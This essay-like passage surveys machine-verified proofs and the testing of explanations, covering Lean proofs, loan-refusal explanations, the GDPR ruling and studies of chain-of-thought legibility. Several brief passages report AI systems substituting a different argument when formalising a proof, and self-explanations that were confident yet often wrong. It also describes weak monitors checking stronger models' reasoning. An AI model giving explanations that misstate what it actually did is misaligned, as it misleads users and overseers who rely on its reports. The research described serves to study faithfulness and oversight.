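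In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof meant changing the meaning of "proof". He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over the whole argument and check it. Nobody had done that here. Mathematicians who accepted the theorem were partly relying on evidence that a machine had run correctly, which made their belief more like belief in an experimental result. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveyability concerns how people find out whether something is a proof, and that a proof too long to survey is still a proof.

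Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true. In his view, people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem held. This is hard to reconcile with De Toffoli and Duede's conclusion, because Thurston agrees that something is missing but still treats the theorem as known.

Tymoczko's objection is weaker for the Riemann proof than for Appel and Haken's 1976 proof, whose readers had to trust a program that nobody had formally verified. The Riemann proof has passed several checkers, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the checks. Whether a computer has worked properly is still an empirical question, but so is whether a referee has read a long proof properly.

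Thurston's complaint, however, applies much more strongly to the Riemann proof than to Appel and Haken's. Appel and Haken devised their strategy themselves, and a student can follow it in an afternoon. The computer checked a long series of similar cases, and reading the nine-hundredth wouldn't teach anybody much. People didn't write the full argument of the Riemann proof, and they don't know which of its lines contain the important ideas.

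Length is not the main reason nobody yet understands such a proof. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude's proof is 13 million lines long, nearly as long as the Riemann proof, because Lean requires every step, however trivial. But number theorists had understood a proof of that theorem for decades before Claude wrote out the details, so they don't need to read the Lean file.

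Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it has about 76,000 lines and also passed all the checks. Reading it at one line a second would take 21 hours instead of 197 days. A determined mathematician could probably survey that, confirming each step, and still have no idea why the steps lead to the result. A proof can therefore be surveyable, as Tymoczko asked, without giving the understanding that Thurston wanted.

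The argument is partly understood, because people began trying to extract its ideas at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into a hard estimate about primes, a fairly standard deduction that rules out zeros on one side of Riemann's line, and a symmetry that rules them out on the other. Nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate.

### When the readable proof is a different proof

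Publishing a readable paper beside the Lean code may not let people study the paper and rely on the code, because the two can contain different arguments. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose manuscript and Lean version argue differently in places.

Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the proof in Lean. The faulty proof says that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that this can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 but the factorised one is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean has verified the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

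In another test, the written proof was correct. It showed that a certain sum can't be negative by changing to coordinates that turn it into a sum of squares. ChatGPT's Lean proof found a sum of squares without changing coordinates, so someone who studied the written proof would learn a different argument from the one Lean checked.

An AI that translates a written proof into Lean is likely to change parts of the argument. It drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof counts as success, so if a step in the original is wrong, or just awkward to formalise, the quickest way to finish may be to replace it.

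The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof are more technical. One lemma limits how large a certain function can be. The manuscript uses four extra derivatives of the input (a derivative measures how quickly something changes), and the Lean version uses five. The manuscript breaks the function into waves and must show that their sizes have a finite sum. With four extra derivatives, the wave with frequency k contributes at most about 1/k³, which is already small enough, but the Lean proof uses a fifth to get 1/k⁴. The printed lemma is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. This probably doesn't affect the final theorem, because the functions involved are smooth and so have as many derivatives as the proof needs.

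A second, deeper mismatch is in how the two versions limit an effect of pressure. The manuscript cites a known theorem about the operation that recovers pressure from velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operation, but has to bring in the rate at which velocity changes from place to place. The two bounds differ, and neither simply follows from the other. A mathematician who works through this passage in the manuscript will learn an argument that the Lean code does not contain.

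Bastounis and colleagues say that the manuscript needs ordinary peer review because the Lean code can't establish that its proof is correct. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. Their advice is good, but they overstate the case when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. Such a proof shows that the conclusion is true, which rules out one way for the written proof to fail, and it supports any written lemma that matches a formal one.

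They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case, but it's easy to prove that many individual programs stop. Likewise, it may still be possible to translate a particular paper faithfully.

The manuscript is partly unfaithful to the verified proof, in the sense used for the multiplication example. Like "240 + 168 = 408", it may still give a good reason why the result is true, and once experts have checked the reasoning, that could satisfy a reader who wants to understand the theorem. To find out what Lean verified, though, the reader has to look at the code.

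The Riemann proof avoids this mismatch for now, as Torres notes, because it has no written version that could disagree with the code. The problem will arise as soon as people write one. Rubinstein has already drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, marking where it falls short of a proof and what it takes from the Lean code. The guide reduces the hard part of the argument to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A smoother account without these warnings would be easier to read, but readers might wrongly assume that Lean had checked it.

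## What an explanation must do for the person who receives it

A usable explanation lets a particular person do something they could not do before, such as predict a system's next answer, find an error, contest a decision or extend a result. Anyone who writes a readable guide to the Riemann proof, for example, has to decide what to leave out. A number theorist who hopes to extend the proof needs different details from a student who wants the main idea, and an accurate guide could still fail both of them.

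### What people want when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Most researchers trying to make AI explainable had relied on their own sense of a good explanation. Miller thought this was a mistake because the people who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge what will help everyone else.

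People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it labelled another picture as a fly rather than a beetle, the answer should mention eyes instead, because both insects have six legs but, in Miller's simplified table of features, the fly has five eyes and the beetle two. The program may have counted the legs both times, but the leg count answers only the first question.

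People also expect an explanation to name only one or two causes. Miller mentions a story, only a few paragraphs long, about a fatal car accident whose full causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to choose the unusual causes. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed oxygen too, but people already know that oxygen is present at every launch.

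Statistics make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got the same mark. A bank gives much the same kind of answer if it tells a customer who was refused a loan that people with similar files often fail to repay.

Finally, people judge an explanation against what they already believe, and they prefer a single cause that explains several facts. In one experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They favored the explanation that she was pregnant over one in which she had stopped exercising and had two separate illnesses.

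These preferences are often sensible, but they would also lead people to accept Claude's false explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, because that explanation is short and familiar. Miller treats truth as necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient. An explanation of a machine's reasoning therefore has to be faithful to that reasoning as well as suited to its reader.

### Understanding as an ability

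People may like an explanation and still be unable to use it. Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding something is the ability to make correct inferences about it, especially about what would happen if something were different. People may show this ability by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do or explaining it to others. The more what-if questions they can answer, the better they understand it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that different kinds of understanding correspond to different sets of questions. A driver should know what will happen if she brakes on ice, while a mechanic should also know what will happen if the brake pads are too thin.

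The philosopher Henk de Regt similarly argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* (2018) that a scientific theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. One sign of this is that they can see the theory's typical consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who has grasped the clock method of addition can see, without working out any cosines, that neighbouring answers are harder to tell apart on a 113-hour clock than on a 12-hour one.

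As scientists' skills change over time, so do the theories they find intelligible. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, recall that Lord Kelvin's test for understanding something in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory made that test untenable. Schrödinger still complained that one version of the theory could not be visualised, while Heisenberg thought physicists could understand it anyway.

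Skill in using a theory doesn't make the theory true, however. De Regt also requires explanations to be consistent and fit the evidence, but the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects that a just-so story, made up to fit the known facts, could meet all these conditions. Similarly, an engineer might become skilled at using a false account of how a machine works, and notice the error only when the machine did something the account ruled out.

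*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) approaches understanding through computer programs, the subject of Letovsky's doctoral thesis in the 1980s. Suppose a program goes through a list of prices, stores the highest so far and replaces it whenever it finds a higher one. An experienced programmer recognizes this as "find the maximum" and stops thinking about the separate steps. Letovsky's software was meant to do something similar. It searched a program for patterns from a library and replaced each one with a call to the library. Letovsky hoped this would make the program shorter and easier to understand.

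Letovsky now suggests that a proof's comprehensibility may depend largely on its length when written in terms of a shared library of definitions and theorems. By this measure, the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much shorter for number theorists, who already know its main ideas. But the measure works only if readers understand the library. If somebody stored Alpöge's entire proof there under a single name, the next proof to use it might need only one line, but nobody would understand the Riemann hypothesis any better.

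### One refused loan

If understanding is an ability, the natural way to judge an explanation is by what it helps someone do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does this for a developer who uses explanations to repair a model. The measure of success is how accurate the repaired model is on new data. The same idea applies to other people and other tasks:

value of an explanation = how well the person does with it − how well they do without it

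The value can be high for one task and zero for another, even when the person and the explanation stay the same.

Suppose that a bank's program approves a loan when

income − debts ≥ $30,000

Ana earns $40,000 and owes $5,000. But the bank's file still lists a $10,000 car loan that she has paid off, so the program calculates 40,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 and refuses her. The bank could truthfully tell her any of the following.

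| What the bank tells Ana | Predict other decisions | Find the error | Contest the refusal | Extend the rule to new kinds of customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With $5,000 more income, you would have been approved" | Only for higher incomes | No | No | No |
| "Income minus debts must be at least $30,000" | Yes | Shows that something is wrong, but not what | Gives her a reason to demand her file | No |
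| "Our file lists an income of $40,000 and debts of $15,000" | No | Yes | Proves the file wrong, but not that it mattered | No |
| "People repay loans out of what is left after their other debts" | Only roughly | No | No | Yes |

The statement about $5,000 more income is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use almost the same loan example and report that machine learning researchers have made this the standard way to explain a decision to the person it affects. Counterfactual explanations are easy to understand and produce, and they don't require anyone to look inside the model.

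The explanation would help Ana if she were deciding whether to take a better-paid job. But it wouldn't let her predict that paying off $5,000 of debt would work as well. It also draws her attention to her income, which the bank has recorded correctly. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

Ana can work out from the rule that she should have $35,000 left, so the refusal makes no sense. She can see the old car loan in the file. She needs both the rule and the file to contest the decision, because she has to show that the file is wrong and that correcting it would change the answer.

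Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from getting a better one next time. Advice to earn $5,000 more assumes that the refusal was right, whereas contesting it starts from the possibility that it was wrong. They consider systems that learn from data, where the bank approves a loan if

p̂(x̃) > τ

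Here x̃ is the information on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying, and τ is the lowest chance the bank will accept. The information can be wrong, as in Ana's case, and so can the estimate.

Finding an error in the model may not help the applicant much. Suppose an analysis shows that for people like Ana, asking for a bigger loan increases the chance of approval. An engineer would be right to suspect a fault, but it might affect only applicants whose files are slightly different from hers. Freiesleben and colleagues show that several standard methods of explanation can reveal an error somewhere among similar cases without showing that this decision was wrong.

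Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better grounds for overturning a decision. The bank may have used false information that changed the result, it may have ignored other evidence that would have changed it, or equally well-supported models may give different results for the applicant.

Extending the rule takes a different kind of knowledge. If the bank wants to lend to self-employed people, it could apply the same formula to last year's income, but nothing in the formula indicates whether this is wise. Someone who knows that people repay out of what they have left will see that one good year doesn't show what a self-employed person will have left in the next. They might use an average over several years instead. Ana could accept all of this reasoning without finding out about the car loan.

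Huang and Grote suggest improving counterfactual explanations by letting people try a limited number of changes of their own. Ana could ask what the program would decide if her debts were $5,000. It would approve the loan, and since her debts really are $5,000, she would know that the bank had the wrong figure. This fits another of Miller's findings, that explaining is normally a conversation in which one answer leads to the next question. But Ana would have to think to ask about her debts, and the original explanation gave her no reason to.

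### Feeling that you understand

If the bank told Ana only that she needed $5,000 more income, she might well feel that she understood the refusal, but that feeling would be a poor guide to what she could do with the explanation. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily overestimate how well they understand ordinary objects.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Ylikoski reports that across several studies the ratings fell sharply each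 time participants reconsidered them, and that many participants were shocked by how little they knew.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Ordinary overconfidence would not explain this difference.

Keil suggests that one cause is confusion between levels. Someone who learns what a car's brakes do may feel that they also know how the brake lines and pads work. People seldom have to explain mechanisms, so they get little practice at noticing what they don't know. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. When the object is in front of them, people may mistake what they can see for what they know.

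A short description of an AI system could easily produce the same illusion. "It estimates the sum and looks up the last digit" gives real insight into how Claude added 36 and 59, but a reader may wrongly feel able to explain how the network makes the estimate. But Rozenblit and Keil tested what people thought they knew about household objects, so their results don't show how often explanations from AI systems mislead people.

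Experts can also overestimate how well they understand something. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe a dice problem that Isaac Newton answered in the 1690s. He had to say which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two sixes with twelve, or at least three sixes with eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, but he also gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. According to Shiffrin and colleagues, scientists are particularly likely to think they understand something when they have a model that predicts it well.

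Ylikoski, following Keil, thinks the feeling of understanding helps people decide when they know enough to stop looking, which is sensible when a full investigation would take weeks. But an explanation that satisfies people too early may stop them from asking the question that would have exposed an error. This is a reason for anyone testing an explanation not to rely on readers who say it is clear.

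### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The customer, whom the courts call CK, asked how the agency had reached this result. It sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

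The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued that this was a trade secret, and lost in court in 2019. It still gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the data the agency had used about her, the mathematical formula and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a year of other scores from the same formula, so that CK could check the explanation.

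The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data. The company must give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form.

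The court derived this from the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. So the court held that a company does not meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated.

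The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and comprehensible. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation of some other calculation, and the court said that the agency must explain why its real assessment differed from the favourable result it had given CK. A complex formula could be faithful and still leave her unable to argue with it. The court doesn't object to mathematics as such. Ana's bank also uses a formula, but it is short enough for Ana to check.

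One part of the ruling looks less helpful for contesting decisions. The court said the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, like the one that sent Ana looking for a better-paid job. The GDPR partly makes up for this with a separate right to see one's data and check that they are correct. Ana could use that right to find the old car loan, and a counterfactual about her debts would then show that the loan had made the difference. If her data were correct and the model was at fault, the two rights might still not give her enough to contest the decision.

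The court also ruled that a company wanting to protect a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A judge with an expert's help may therefore study a formula that the customer never sees. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

### Whether a standard can depend on the reader

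Understanding can be tested objectively, even though a letter from the bank may make sense to an accountant but not to Ana. That difference might seem to rule out any standard for judging the explanation, and the philosopher Carl Hempel had a similar worry. He thought that words like "comprehensible" describe the psychology of explanation and have no place in its logic. De Regt and colleagues agree that understanding always involves a person, but deny that this makes it a mere feeling. They quote Michael Scriven, who pointed out in 1962 that examinations test understanding objectively.

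An exam result depends on the student and the syllabus, but it isn't a matter of taste, because the examiners fix the syllabus, the questions and the pass mark beforehand. A regulator could test loan refusal letters the same way. It could hide one important mistake in an applicant's file, then give adults with no financial training a description of the applicant's real circumstances and the bank's letter explaining the refusal. The letter might pass if eight out of ten people find the mistake within fifteen minutes and explain why it matters. The bank couldn't overturn a fail by finding an accountant who understood the letter.

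Someone has to choose which readers an explanation is tested on and what it should help them do. A bank's letters would probably score well if the bank tested them on its own analysts, which is a good reason to give the choice to someone else. The GDPR makes part of that choice. It requires the explanation to be clear to the person whose data the company used, to help that person contest the decision, and to use especially clear language for a child. But it doesn't specify a task to test readers on or a pass mark, so judges still have to decide whether a particular explanation is clear enough.

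## How researchers test whether people can follow

Machine learning researchers proposed testing explanations on people long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates three levels of machine learning that the British AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in an explicit form, such as a list of rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

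A system can be extremely accurate and still be only a weak learner. To find out whether it is an ultra-strong learner, researchers have to test people. The test needs a comparison group because people can learn a lot from examples without any explanation.

### Teaching people a rule

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first such test in 2018. They had run it in December 2016 with 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. The students saw a made-up chemistry problem and had to decide what counted as "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of", but without the family words that would have made it easy.

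Twenty-two of the students studied examples and tried to find the rule. Thirteen wrote one down, and only one of them got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test about the rule. They then read the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. The other 21 students read Metagol's rules without first looking for their own and averaged 4.33. These students had no practice at the puzzle, so practice can't explain most of the first group's improvement.

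By Michie's definition, Metagol was an ultra-strong learner for these students. This was a favourable case, though, because there were only four short rules and the students had already studied logic programming. In a companion experiment, 78 students read similar sets of rules about family trees. Those who worked out an everyday name for a set of rules, such as "grandparent", answered more questions about it correctly. This fits Letovsky's account of the programmer who recognises "find the maximum".

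### Explanations that made people worse

A true explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measured an explanation's value by comparing the average score of people who had it with that of people who had only examples. The value was negative if people with the explanation scored lower.

One study used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning from positions where victory was one, two or three moves away. The researchers translated these rules into English and showed them, with highlights on the board, to 29 people recruited online. Another 29 saw similar positions and learned which moves were right, but not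 why.

For wins in two moves, the explanation helped. The rule is to make a move that gives you two threats and leaves your opponent with none, since your opponent can block only one threat. If explanations made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. For wins in one move, the explanation had no clear effect. For wins in three moves, people who had read the explanation did worse than before, a result that would occur by chance only about once in two hundred times.

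Ai and colleagues think an explanation has to fit within a "cognitive window". It must be short enough to learn, and using it must take less effort than solving the problem directly. Anyone can see a win in one move, so a rule for finding it saves no effort. The rule for winning in three moves has seven parts, and hardly any of the participants recruited online mentioned more than two when asked to describe their strategy. These participants had probably learned part of the rule and applied it wrongly.

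The groups were small, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, partly because many people already played well. The harmful result still deserves attention because the explanation was correct, in plain English and based on the rules the program had learned, so an AI judge could easily have given it the top score.

### Predicting a model's next answer

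A language model rarely has a compact strategy that it could teach. Researchers can instead test whether its explanations help people predict what it will do, which they usually call counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the test in two phases. First, the reader sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts how the model will answer the new one. The reader then predicts again after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanation is useful if it makes the predictions more accurate.

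The reader has to predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. A reader who knows that the model has stored 17 × 25 as 415 should predict that it will give 432 for 17 × 26. A reader who predicted 442, the correct answer, would fail this item.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with 28 volunteers and explanations from GPT-4. All the questions had yes-or-no answers. A typical pair might be "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

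In a study of this size, a gain of two percentage points could be due to chance, and some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question again. But the volunteers became much surer of their predictions without becoming much better at them, a problem that Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and can openers gives reason to fear.

The volunteers' written comments help explain the small gain. Explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and helped little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

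The choice of new questions made a large difference. When the researchers changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without any explanation, so an explanation could hardly improve their accuracy. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, they were right only 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A company could therefore make the same explanations look better or worse by choosing different questions.

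### Reasoning that people rate as hard to follow

Asking people whether they followed some reasoning is quicker than testing them on it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people this about four kinds of written reasoning and also measured how well each kind worked for training models.

The questions were about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time. There were four kinds of reasoning. The first was DeepSeek R1's own chains of thought, from questions it had answered correctly. The second was summaries of those chains that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words. The third was explanations of the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's chains. For the fourth, an ordinary algorithm generated steps that picked out the relevant facts, and a program could check that these steps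 were correct.

Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on each kind of reasoning, always with correct final answers. They then recruited 100 people, showed each five examples of one kind, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

| Reasoning | Accuracy of models trained on it | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's chains of thought | Highest for three of the four models | 3.46 | 4.65 |
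| Summaries of the chains | Usually in between | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | Usually in between | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Algorithm's correct steps | Among the lowest for all four | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The paper calls the ratings medians, though figures like 3.46 are more likely to be averages. R1's reasoning chains scored worst on every measure of interpretability, and readers found them the most frustrating. The algorithm's steps were the easiest to follow, but as training material they did about as poorly as deliberately incorrect steps.

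If this result holds more widely, developers who choose training material only for accuracy will tend to choose text that people find hard to read. The next model will learn from that text, and nothing in the process will make its reasoning clearer. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance and should produce separate explanations for people. Those explanations would help readers, but they would also bring back the problem with "240 + 168 = 408", because an explanation can be clear without describing what the system did.

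The experiment doesn't show that R1's chains help models *because* people find them hard. The chains also differ from the algorithm's steps in length and in how much they explore, and a model might learn from either difference. An edited version that kept all the exploration but was easier to read might train models equally well. The experiment also used only models with at most 8 billion parameters and simple questions that ordinary readers could answer themselves.

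Another weakness of the ratings is that nobody asked the participants to find a mistake in the reasoning or use it to answer a new question. They might have rated a neat but wrong explanation just as highly, and Hong and Roth's volunteers show how far people's confidence can exceed their ability. Participants also rated what the study calls faithfulness, but they could only check the reasoning for gaps and compare it with the listed facts. They couldn't tell whether it matched the process inside the model.

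The ratings of mental demand are more trustworthy, since people can judge reasonably well how hard they have just worked. These ratings matter because a reader who finds five reasoning chains exhausting is unlikely to check hundreds of them carefully.

### An AI judge as the reader

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI system as the reader instead. Emmons and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to score chains of thought for legibility and coverage. The model's instructions include several sample answers to a question about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

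An answer that names Pythagoras's theorem and works through √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 gets 4 out of 4 for both legibility and coverage. The same arithmetic without the theorem's name gets 3 for coverage, and "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2, though both answers are perfectly legible. An answer in which the writer is swimming in a lake and sees clouds shaped like the right numbers gets 2 on each scale, because it isn't clear that the writer is doing mathematics.

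To check the judge, the researchers damaged good chains. They put some into code or an invented language, and removed important steps from others. The legibility score fell sharply for the coded chains, and the coverage score fell for those with missing steps. So the judge can detect severe damage of kinds the researchers thought of. These checks did not measure whether real readers could use the chains that scored well.

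When Emmons and colleagues applied the judge to five models' correct answers to hard questions, every model scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, the test is more useful for detecting a decline than for ranking models. A company could run it on each new version of a model and investigate if the score suddenly dropped.

Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own ability creates a problem. A chain gets full marks for coverage only if it includes every step that isn't trivial, and the judge decides which steps are trivial. A more capable judge may fill in a gap so easily that it gives full marks to a chain a person couldn't follow.

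### A weaker model as the reader

Roytburg and colleagues avoid asking for an opinion by having weaker models try to finish a stronger model's reasoning. They repeat this with longer and longer openings, then average the weaker model's accuracy over all the lengths. They call the result first-order transfer utility:

FOTU = (1/|X|) × Σ<sub>x∈X</sub> μ(x)

X is the set of cut-off points, which are 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of the chain, and |X| is the number of cut-off points. μ(x) is the share of problems that the weaker models get right after reading the first x% of the chain.

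Suppose there are only three cut-off points, after one third, two thirds and all of the chain. If the weaker model gets 20%, 50% and 80% of problems right at these points, the transfer utility is

(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5

Another set of chains might bring the weaker model to 0%, 10% and 80%. That set's transfer utility would be 0.3 because the earlier parts of its chains helped very little, even though the weaker model does equally well in the end.

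A chain that gave the answer at the start could score 0.8 on this measure without explaining anything, because the weaker model could reach 80% at all three points. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the rankings using only the text before the right answer first appeared, and the order of the models stayed broadly the same. They also report a second-order measure, which is higher when the points at which the weaker model first succeeds are spread evenly through the chain.

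They applied these measures to 84,396 chains from 12 reasoning models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The readers were two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. More accurate reasoning models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Controlling for chain length barely changed the correlation, to −0.37.

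This tendency is modest, is based on only twelve models, and has exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and had the highest transfer utility, so an accurate model can still write reasoning that helps a weaker one.

Transfer utility also partly indicates how easily a weak model can check a stronger one's work. In one experiment, the researchers had a model insert a wrong answer partway through a chain and carry it to the end. On mathematics problems, when a weak monitor flagged a chain as wrong, it was more often correct if the chain came from a model with high transfer utility. On science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small model can check a line of algebra using only the text in front of it, but it needs prior knowledge to check a claim about chemistry.

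### Whether an AI reader can replace a person

DeepSeek R1 appears in three of these studies, and its results depend heavily on who or what was reading.

| Reader of R1's reasoning | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Bhambri and colleagues | Whether readers felt they could follow it | 3.46 out of 5, the lowest of four kinds of reasoning |
| AI judge, in Emmons and colleagues | Whether the text was readable and had the necessary steps | 99% for legibility, 98% for coverage |
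| Weaker models, in Roytburg and colleagues | Whether part of it helped them finish the problem | Third highest of 12 models |

The studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but length probably explains much of the difference. Emmons and colleagues tell their judge not to penalise a chain for being long or for trying wrong approaches. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, longer chains tended to have higher transfer utility. A small model can process thousands of tokens of false starts, while a person may give up or lose track of the argument. But a person may also have knowledge that a small model lacks, and could find a chain adequate when the small model fails. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility for weak models could differ from legibility for people.

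*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies using AI readers in prediction tests by citing earlier work in which prediction scores rose and fell with people's judgements of how useful the explanations were. But the AI judges in Hong and Roth's study behaved quite differently from the human volunteers. Explanations improved the judges' accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points on average, and the volunteers' by two. On the items that people had also answered, the AI judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since the judge could classify an item as having too little information to infer an answer, while the volunteers had to guess.

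An AI reader may also do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how a simpler program would classify texts, such as short biographies by profession. The program was wrong on half the test items, so a reader that classified every text correctly would score only 50%. With no explanation and no examples of the program's behaviour, the AI readers still scored above 70% on several sets of texts. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the program's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

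Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method described the program's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "faculty". On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the AI readers scored the same on average with both methods. Explanations made more difference on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, so the AI readers were making some use of them.

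Researchers can try to force an AI reader to use the explanation by replacing profession names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0". But Poché and colleagues found that the highest scores then went to an "explanation" that only revealed which profession each label stood for. They recommend that every such test include a useless explanation like this one, more cases where the program is wrong, and several different AI readers.

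The choice of AI reader can reverse a result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak AI readers predict the models' answers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Strong readers could already predict the answers fairly well, so believing the explanations was more likely to make their predictions worse. It is an open question whether a given person would resemble the weak readers or the strong ones.

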